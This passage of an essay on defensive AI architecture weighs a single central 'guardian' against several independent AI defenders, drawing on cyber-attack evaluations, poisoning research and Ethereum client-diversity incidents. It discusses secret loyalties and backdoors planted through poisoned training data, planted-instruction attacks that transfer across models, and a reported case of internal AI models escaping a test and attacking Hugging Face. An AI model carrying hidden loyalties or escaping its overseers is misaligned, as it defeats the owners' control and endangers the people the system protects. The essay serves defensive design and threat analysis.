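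States might also sabotage a guardian openly. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the argument that capable countries would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project before it gave the rival an insurmountable advantage. The paper is about the race to build superintelligence, but other countries could see a guardian under one country's control as much the same threat. The choice of architecture therefore affects how many attackers there are as well as which target they prefer.

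### The falling price of an attack

AI agents could reduce the labor needed to attack each additional defender, because software that has broken into one network can start on the next without new staff. The newest official evidence comes from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models. Its hardest test is a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, without human help and with their cyber safeguards switched off. Unlike in an easier test that Mythos Preview first completed in April, the institute had not planted a way in.

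*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the newer model succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median of $168 and 15.4 hours. Its predecessor needed $429 and 42.6 hours, and an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. At $168 each, attacks on seven networks like the one in the test would cost less than $1,200 in model usage.

Subverting a defensive AI would be harder than this test. Chen Xiyu (2026) explains in Yicai's *OpenAI Cracks the Hardest “Hacking Exam” in Five Hours* that the network was smaller than a typical company's, no security staff were watching it, and a configuration mistake gave the models more internal access at the start than the institute had intended. The test therefore can't show whether the models could avoid detection or stay hidden for long, the skills an attacker would need most to subvert a defender.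 The institute still regards the results as a minimum estimate of what the models can do.

AI might also make ordinary defenders easier to attack without doing the same to the best-protected systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests of whether models can find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and on 39% of the hard ones, compared with 17%. Neither model solved any in the highest category, Elite. If AI raised the attacker's chance of subverting each ordinary defender from 10% to 20%, the chance of subverting a majority would rise from 0.27% to 3.3%. The guardian would then be the safer design if the attacker's chance against it stayed at 2%.

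Its advantage might not last, because the attackers' tools are improving quickly. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, with length measured by the time a human expert needs. A rich attacker can still get further than a poor one with the same model. In the institute's tests of how spending affects success, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after their budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

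Developers can monitor and ban users of a model they host, but not users of a model that anyone can download. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two leading downloadable models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. A long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with the downloadable GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far. If the gap stays that short, even criminal groups could have tools comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra during 2027, and no developer could cut them off.

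An attacker can also save money by reusing an attack. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) tested attacks refined on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 against agents running other models. Planted instructions succeeded 60% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, about 36% to 40% against two newer GPT models, and only about 4% to 6% against two Claude models. Making an agent carry out one harmful request falls far short of subverting a defender, but the range shows how much the cost of attacking the next defender could vary. If an attack that had worked on one of seven defenders had an independent 40% chance against each of the other six, it would capture a majority 46% of the time, compared with about 0.1% if the chance were 4%.

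Some of an attacker's costs don't fall as computing gets cheaper. Suppose subverting each defender requires a $1 million break-in and a $20 million operation to recruit an engineer. Subverting four defenders would cost $84 million, and still $80 million if AI made the break-ins free. Separate defenders therefore lose little of their advantage if the attacker needs a different person inside each one, but they lose much more if software can do the whole job.

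### Sceptics and AI defenders

Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, thinks people greatly exaggerate the threat of AI attacks. In MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie*, written before the Zero Energy results, he points out that criminals automated most attacks long ago and have little reason to replace cheap tools that work. The best attacking model, Mythos Preview, took over a deliberately vulnerable and undefended network in only three of ten attempts, and he estimates that each success cost between $8,000 and $42,000, enough for a criminal to hire several people.

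His point about cost is out of date, since GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a better-protected network every time for a small fraction of the price. His observation that criminals rarely used AI may still have been right when he made it. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, considers existing models capable of sophisticated attacks, but that is a claim about ability, not about how often criminals use them. A state trying to subvert a defensive AI has much stronger reasons to adopt new tools than a gang that already makes money with old ones.

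Hutchins is more persuasive about defence. An attacking AI needs only to reach its goal and can usually tell whether a step worked. A defending AI must sort through far more information, avoid false alarms and keep services running while it works out what the intruder has taken. He would rather stop intruders with ordinary measures, such as storing passwords where a compromised machine can't reach them and automatically disconnecting any machine that shows clear signs of theft. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave similar advice after the AI Security Institute published the Zero Energy results. Chen Xiyu reports that the Centre told organizations to disconnect systems that don't need the internet, fix flaws within hours and retire old equipment that nobody can maintain.

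These measures would help the seven defenders more than the guardian if the weaker owners adopted them, because the guardian's owners would probably already have them. But a government with a small security team may know what to do and still take a week to repair a flaw that an AI agent can exploit in an afternoon.

Defenders can use AI to find their own flaws before attackers do. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre recommend this alongside basic security measures. The partners in Project Glasswing already do it. A guardian's owners would have an advantage because they could get the newest model early and would have only one system to check and repair. The owners of seven separate defenders could share what they find where they run the same software,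 but each would still have to make its own repairs. An attacker would have longer to exploit the slowest.

AI could also help the seven by watching for attempts, which matters most when attempts are nearly free. The seven stay harder to subvert than the single guardian as long as each attempt has more than about a 1.5% chance of ending the campaign. Some evidence suggests that real organizations can notice automated attacks. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Hugging Face announced in July that it had detected an autonomous attack on its systems, and that OpenAI revealed days later that its own models were responsible. But those models had escaped from a test, and nobody was directing them to stay hidden for years.

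### Deterrence by betrayal

The Center for AI Safety, an American research organization, argues that the threat of subversion could make governments and companies more careful with AI, an effect it calls "deterrence by betrayal". *The Pope’s Encyclical & AI Betrayal Could Deter Reckless AI Use* summarizes the center's argument. Many people have reasons to turn an AI against its owners. A country could make an enemy's autonomous weapons fire on their own side, a developer could give its models secret instructions to betray a government, and an engineer who lost a job to AI could take revenge. Poisoning public training data may cost very little, and developers can't reliably filter out the poisoned data or keep every hacker away from their models. Decision-makers who understand this may hesitate to rely on AI where the stakes are high, or to let it train its successors.

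The poisoning experiments described earlier installed only crude behaviours, which suit sabotage better than control, so the claim that subversion takes few resources needs qualifying. Even so, deterrence requires only that owners can't rule subversion out. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* calls on researchers to develop defences against hidden loyalties, and if they succeed, the threat of subversion will deter less.

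The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Research Roundup* (2026) explains that advanced AI concentrates power, which gives adversaries a reason to subvert it, and that a hidden backdoor can do more harm as a model gains power and access to sensitive systems. Both points apply more strongly to one central guardian than to many defenders. A government that joined a guardian could lose everything the guardian protects through a single successful betrayal, which other members might be planning. It would risk less by running its own defender, and it could choose who works on it.

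However, a government that risks less will also be less cautious. Seven governments could each decide that their own system was worth the risk, and together build a group in which the same poisoned data had reached several models. The owners of a single guardian would at least have to consider the whole loss when deciding whether to build it.

Attackers can also be deterred. The essay on hidden goals notes that a person who installs a secret loyalty risks their career, money and freedom, and must also get the loyalty exactly right. If controlling an AI's goals is very hard, the attacker may hand power to a model that serves nobody. According to the essay, these risks probably won't stop everyone, because some people might accept a 90% risk of losing control to AI for a 10% chance of a superintelligence loyal to them. In the seven-defender example, an expected penalty of 1.7 would make it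 unprofitable to attack a single defender, where the expected gain is 1.4, but would not deter an attack on the guardian, where the expected gain is 2. A state that attacks in secret may face no penalty.

Deterrence by betrayal also has a drawback when the AI is defensive. When a country abandons a risky weapons programme, it gives up an advantage and its rivals may be safer. But if governments abandoned defensive AI because they couldn't trust it, everyone would be more exposed to engineered pandemics and cyberattacks, including the country whose threats had deterred them.

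## Designs that raise the cheapest route to control

Deterrence won't stop every attacker, so owners also have to make control expensive. An attacker who wants to cut a country off from the network will compare the ways of getting four of the seven votes and choose the cheapest. In an example with invented figures, the attacker has four ways to get those votes.

| Route to four votes | Cost to the attacker |
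|---|---|
| Take over the account that sets the voting rules | $5 million |
| Tamper with an update channel that serves four defenders | $20 million |
| Tamper with a software library that all seven use | $40 million |
| Subvert the four weakest defenders one at a time | $100 million |

Only the cheapest route to control matters, as with a single guardian. Doubling every government's own security would leave the cost of control at $5 million, while protecting the voting account would raise it to $20 million.

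Real owners don't know how hard each route to control would be for an attacker. Banerjee and Aarne recommend government-led exercises to find weak points, in which teams from intelligence agencies test AI developers' infrastructure and private security companies try to poison leading models. Owners of a defensive system would need such an exercise for each goal an attacker might have, because the possible routes depend on the goal, and a smuggler, for example, might need to control only one defender.

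### Splitting control of one guardian

A guardian's owners can get some of the protection of a threshold without building a second system. They can require several people or governments to approve each new model and each drastic command, and enforce the rule with a threshold signature. The secret key that signs commands is divided into n shares, so that any k holders, but no fewer, can sign.

The simplest version uses the fact that two points determine a straight line. Suppose the key is 5 and the owners choose the line y = 5 + 3x. They give three holders one height each, 8 at x = 1, 11 at x = 2 and 14 at x = 3. Any two holders can work out the line's height at x = 0, which is the key. The first two, for example, can calculate 2 × 8 − 11 = 5.

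They can also sign without showing each other their shares. If signing a message M means multiplying it by the key, the first holder sends 8M, the second sends 11M, and anyone can combine them:

2(8M) − 11M = 5M

This is the signature the whole key would have produced, although nobody assembled the key. Real schemes use a form of multiplication that nobody can feasibly reverse, so sending 8M does not reveal the 8. For higher thresholds, they use curves that take more points to determine.

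The internet's naming system has relied on shared control since 2010. DNSSEC is a set of digital signatures that lets a computer check whether the address it received for a website is genuine. Each level of the system authenticates the level below, starting with the root key at the top. Tamper-resistant devices at two American sites hold this key, and staff must hold a public ceremony to use it. Each site has seven assigned volunteers from the internet community, and at least three of them must take part.

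Each device contains the whole key, so this is multi-party approval, not a threshold signature. Anyone who could extract the key from a device would not need the volunteers' approval. The rule can also weaken in an emergency. When the pandemic stopped travel in April 2020, several volunteers sent their safe-deposit box keys to the organization's staff and took part remotely.

Replacing the root key is slow. According to *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers* by IANA, which manages the key, the new one was published in January 2025. Many systems automatically trust a new key after it has appeared with the old key's signature for a set period. The new key replaced the old one 21 months later, on 11 October 2026. *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS, says that the switch went to plan, although some systems were affected, and that the old key will be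 revoked in January 2027. A guardian's owners could not wait two years to replace a stolen key. They would also have to make sure that a thief could not use the old key to sign a new one.

Shared control of a guardian is cheap compared with running seven systems, and it makes a lone insider much less dangerous. The odds are the same as for seven independent defenders: if each signer has a 10% chance of being corrupt, a rule requiring five of seven signatures fails about 0.02% of the time. But signatures, like fingerprints, don't protect against a secret loyalty that the tests missed. The signers also have to be independent of each other, and the rule does little to restrain a president who can dismiss all seven.

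### Hardening the components that defenders share

Some shared components have no good substitute. Seven governments can't buy leading chips from seven different manufacturers, so they have to make the source they share as secure as they can.

Ethereum, a public blockchain maintained by thousands of independently run computers, shows how useful this can be. Its operators can choose between programs from several teams, but these programs share some parts. *The triage is the product* (Baxevanis, 2026) describes how the Ethereum Foundation used AI agents to search the network's code for flaws. The agents found one in a networking library that the programs depend on, and it would have let an outsider crash machines remotely.

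Most of the agents' reports were wrong or repeated known problems. The foundation accepted a report only if it came with a demonstration that worked on the real software. Almost no reports on mature, heavily audited code passed this test, but more did on less-explored code. Money for hardening may therefore do the most good in shared libraries that few people have examined. Baxevanis also warns that the agents are bad at finding flaws that appear only after a series of valid steps, so a patient attacker may still find a flaw where the agents found none.

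Hardening one shared component has limited effect if another is just as weak. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of subverting all seven defenders through each of two shared components, and a 0.27% chance of subverting a majority one by one if both of those attacks fail. The attacker's total chance of success is 10%. Cutting the risk from one component to 0.5% lowers the total to 5.7%. Cutting both to 0.5% lowers it to 1.3%, below the guardian's 2%.

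### Diversifying where one failure is enough

When owners can't make a shared component secure enough, they can use several versions of it. This matters most for components that reach at least four defenders. Suppose three defenders use one base model, two use a second and two use a third, while a single update channel serves four of them. Adding a second update channel would protect the joint vote much more than adding a fourth base model.

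Ethereum is a useful test because people have measured which programs its operators use and what happens when one fails. The operators, called validators, deposit at least 32 ether, the network's currency, and vote on which block of transactions comes next. They need an execution client to process the transactions and a consensus client to handle the voting. Several teams write competing versions of each client to a common specification.

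A block becomes final once validators with two-thirds of the deposits have backed it. A faulty client run by more than one-third of the network can therefore stop blocks from becoming final, which corresponds to sabotage. If more than two-thirds run it, it can make an invalid chain final, which corresponds to control.

A client between the two limits can still be dangerous. If finality stops for long, the network gradually reduces the deposits of validators who are not voting, so that the rest can reach two-thirds again. Edgington (2026), in *Part 2*, of a technical guide to Ethereum, points out that this can also help an invalid chain. Suppose a faulty client has 56% of the deposits and the other 44% refuse to follow it. The invalid chain becomes final when the others have lost a share x of their deposits, where

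56 / (56 + 44(1 − x)) = 2/3

This gives an x of about 36%. Losses on that scale would take weeks, so engineers would probably have time to repair the client. A council of AI defenders that removed silent members to keep working could have the same problem, and an attacker might need to subvert fewer defenders than the rules appear to require.

The most popular consensus client, Lighthouse, is between the two limits. Ethereum's guide, *Client diversity*, put its share at 43% in October 2025, followed by Prysm at 31%. Lido, a service that spreads its customers' deposits among many operators, put Lighthouse at 51% of the whole network at the end of that year. Among execution clients, *Client diversity* put Geth at 41% and Nethermind at 38%, while stake.fish's *The State of Ethereum in 2026* estimated Geth at about 50%, down from 85%. The estimates differ partly because it is not always clear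 which consensus client an operator is running.

### What happened when clients failed

On 4 December 2025, nearly all the Ethereum machines running Prysm became overloaded while checking votes from other machines that had probably fallen behind the network. Offchain Labs, which develops Prysm, reports in *Mainnet postmortems* that participation fell to 75% and the network missed 18.5% of its blocks over about four and a half hours. The network kept finalizing blocks because Prysm had less than a third of the network, and users barely noticed.

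The same fault in Lighthouse would have stopped finality. U.Today reports that Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, considered an occasional delay in finality of a few hours acceptable because the chain keeps adding blocks in the meantime. A defensive system can tolerate less delay, since a saboteur may need only a few hours.

Running different programs did not protect Holesky, a network that developers use for testing, in February 2025. Seri-Levi explains in *The Pectra Holesky Incident* that three execution clients, Geth, Nethermind and Besu, which together had more than two-thirds of the network, all had the same wrong setting and accepted an invalid block. Developers found the cause within an hour and quickly corrected it, but by then most validators had voted for the invalid chain. Machines that tried to rejoin kept following that chain because it had the most votes, and Lighthouse's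 developers had to add a way to reject the bad block by hand. An owner who counted only the programs would have treated the three as independent and missed the setting they shared.

These were accidents. The clearest deliberate case is from 2016, when attackers slowed Ethereum by making Geth repeat a slow disk operation tens of thousands of times per block. According to *Client diversity*, other clients did not have the weakness and kept the network running while Geth's developers fixed it.

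All of these cases tested whether a network keeps working, and in none of them had anyone secretly altered a client to serve their own interests. Ethereum's clients also follow an exact specification, so a client that works correctly can check whether a block is valid. AI defenders would have to judge whether a laboratory was dangerous, and two honest defenders could disagree. Ethereum is therefore better evidence about shared faults and sabotage than about hidden loyalties.

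### Operators who prefer the popular program

Ethereum has struggled to keep its clients diverse even though validators have a financial reason to avoid the largest one. The penalty for backing a conflicting chain grows with the number of validators who do it together, and can reach the full 32 ether. Yet Edgington recorded Prysm's share at 68.1% in January 2022, and when that share later fell, Lighthouse replaced Prysm as the client with more than a third.

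Operators choose popular programs partly because the alternatives may be worse. In 2024 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, one of the largest validators, said Geth was the only execution client that had met its technical requirements since 2020 (Cointelegraph, 2024). By the second quarter of 2026 it supported three execution clients, according to its *Ethereum Validator Performance Report Q2 2026*, but its only consensus clients were the two most popular, Lighthouse and Prysm.

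A fault in a smaller client can also lead its users to switch to the largest one. Offchain Labs noted that Lighthouse might have more than 56% of the network eight days after the Prysm fault. But a reader commenting on *A Consensus Layer Client Diversity Snapshot* pointed out that validators had done little switching, so the size of the effect is unclear.

Large buyers have had more success. At the end of 2025, no consensus client had more than 33% of Lido's validators. Lido then published criteria for assessing its operators. By mid-2026, its two most popular execution clients each had about a third of its main group of validators, the lowest concentration since it started, according to Lido's *Staking Modules Updates*. Governments could similarly write a limit into the treaty that creates a council of defenders, and measure each supplier's share every year. Without such a rule, each government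 would have good reason to pick the best model and leave diversity to the others.

An operator can also run several clients. LambdaClass' *Six months of ethrex in production* quotes one operator that runs five execution clients and six consensus clients. Some operators use software that votes only when enough of their clients agree. *Majority Fork Protection Through Distributed Validator Technology* proposes a similar safeguard for a validator whose key is split among several operators. If those operators use different clients, they can decline to vote for a faulty chain. At the end of 2025, Lido had more than 22,000 validators with split keys, which held about 2% of all deposits on Ethereum. But splitting a key does not protect against a faulty client if every holder runs the same one.

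A network can also vary its mix of programs over time. In *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Dynamic Network Diversity*, Chen, Cam and Xu (2021) simulated networks that swap programs either on a schedule or after detecting an attack. Swapping after an attack was usually much more effective, while scheduled swaps helped only when they were widespread and frequent, which made them expensive. Owners of defensive AI could respond with a swap only to subversions they notice.

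*Vulnerability-Aware Resilient Networks* (Zhang, Cho and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that keeps each machine's software but changes the connections between machines. It removes links between machines with the same vulnerable software and adds links between machines with different software. In the paper's simulations, this limited the spread of an attack better than reassigning the programs did. Owners who can't replace a common program could at least remove direct links between the defenders that use it.

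### Staggering updates

If all seven defenders install a new release on the same day, a bad one reaches all of them. Owners can instead give it to three defenders, wait two weeks, and give it to the other four. If each of the first three has an independent 5% chance per day of noticing a problem, there is an 88% chance that at least one of them notices before the release reaches a majority.

This works well against faults that appear quickly, like the one in CrowdStrike's update, but does little against an attacker who can stay hidden. SolarWinds' customers ran altered software for about nine months before anyone raised the alarm, so a two-week wait would not have helped them.

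Delay is also dangerous when the new release fixes a flaw. While three defenders have the new version and four still have the old one, an attacker who knows the flaw can use it to subvert a majority. No schedule avoids this if all seven use the same program, because at least four of them run the same version at every stage. Staggering then replaces the risk of a bad update with the risk of a known flaw. The owners can avoid both risks if no program has more than three users, or if joint decisions need five votes, though three subverted defenders could then block a decision.

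Developers can make a short delay safer by not saying what a fix is for. In July 2026 the developers of Besu released fixes for several flaws and published the details 18 days later, according to *Open-Source Ethereum Execution Client Hyperledger Besu Resolves Security Vulnerability* (Faridi, 2026). Lighthouse's developer, Sigma Prime, did much the same in November, promising to publish details only after operators had been given a chance to install the fix, according to *Sigma Prime Flags Lighthouse Beacon-Node Security Patch as High Priority* (EconoTimes, 2026). Attackers may still find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions, and operators have to install urgent code without knowing what it does. Anyone who controlled the update channel could label a malicious release urgent to try to get it installed everywhere at once. Emergency releases should therefore need at least as many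 approvals as ordinary ones.

Some changes can't be staggered. When Ethereum changed its rules on 3 December 2025, every operator had to have compatible software by the deadline, and the upgrade was listed as mandatory in Lighthouse's release notes. The Prysm fault appeared about five hours after the change. The faulty code had been on test networks for a month, but the conditions that triggered the fault had not occurred there. A council of defenders that changed its voting procedure would similarly have to switch all its members at once, and could prepare by keeping the old procedure ready.

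### Limiting what one defender can do

The fifth measure is the only one that makes a successful attack on a single defender less valuable. In the earlier example, an attacker expected to gain 2 from attacking the guardian. If 40% of the value lies in powers that each defender can use alone, the attacker expects to gain 4.2 from attacking the seven defenders. Moving most of those powers to the joint vote, so that only 10% of the value remains in powers used alone, reduces the expected gain to 1.2.

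Sometimes it is enough to require a second defender's approval. If the defenders of both the exporting and the importing country have to clear a shipment of DNA, a smuggler has to subvert both, which lowers the chance of success from 10% to 1%. But if the two defenders share a component that the smuggler has a 5% chance of compromising, the chance of success is 6%.

Requiring several approvals for every action would make the defence too slow against a fast-moving threat. The owners could let any defender hold a suspicious shipment for three days but require four votes to hold it longer. A subverted defender could still hold one legitimate shipment after another, so the owners would need to limit how often it could act alone. They would also have to decide in advance which actions are easy to reverse, since delaying a shipment usually is but disconnecting a hospital may not be.

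### The costs of adding layers

Each extra program needs its own experts. EconoTimes' *Consensys Plans Post-Quantum and AI Defense Push for Ethereum Clients* (2026) reports that the developers of Teku, a consensus client with about 14% of the network in October 2025, receive roughly 100 reports of possible flaws in a typical year. It adds that the number has risen sharply as AI gets better at finding flaws. Sigma Prime finds that sorting such reports takes a meaningful share of its development time. A council with four models would need four teams able to do this work, and the fourth-best team might not be very good. However, *Client diversity* argues that a dominant program puts too much responsibility on one small team.

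Different programs can also cause each other to fail. In May 2023 Ethereum twice stopped finalizing blocks, and participation fell as low as 30.7%, even though Prysm had only about a third of the network. Offchain Labs explains that some clients, including Lighthouse, vote for an old block when the execution client beside them stops responding. Those votes were valid, but checking them took so much computing power that Prysm and Teku could not keep up. Lighthouse dropped the votes and kept working, which helped the network recover. Client diversity therefore contributed to both the failure and the recovery. AI defenders that exchange evidence and warnings would have many more ways to disrupt each other than programs that exchange votes in a fixed format.

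Extra layers may also be less independent than they look. One Trillion Dollar Security's *Consensus Protocol*, an assessment of Ethereum's risks, warns that many validators rely on the same few companies to assemble their blocks and pass them on. This reduces the benefit of running different client software.

OscarD (2025), in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, makes a more general case against relying on many layers. Even layers that share no component, such as a power supply, may all fail against an attacker skilled enough to get through any number of ordinary protections with little extra effort. If three layers each stop 90% of attackers independently, one attacker in 1,000 gets through. But if the same skilled 10% can defeat every layer, one in ten gets through, and the second and third layers add no protection. OscarD prefers one very secure layer against such an attacker, and adds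 that extra components make the whole defence harder to reason about.

One commenter replied that safety engineers add barriers because none is perfect, and do not weaken each one as a result. OscarD answered that a limited budget forces a choice between adding barriers and strengthening each one. Both points apply to AI defenders. Banerjee and Aarne recommend protecting AI models by securing the developer's infrastructure, auditing the training data, auditing the finished model, and monitoring it in use. These four measures are worth combining if different people run them and keep separate records. If one administrator can alter the data, the audit results and the monitoring logs, an attacker who recruits that administrator can defeat all four.

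### Warning signs

Owners of distributed defenders should suspect that they have built a single target if any of these is true:

- One supplier, program or contractor can reach as many defenders as a joint decision needs, or as many as it takes to block one.
- One person or account can change the voting rules, replace the signing keys or suspend the members.
- Most defenders install new releases before anyone else has tried them.
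- Emergency changes need fewer approvals than routine ones.
- The most popular model gains users every year, and nobody has the authority to stop it.
- The same company certifies most of the defenders, or they all rely on the same test.
- Defenders from different developers keep making the same mistakes.
- Nobody has an up-to-date list of what the defenders share.
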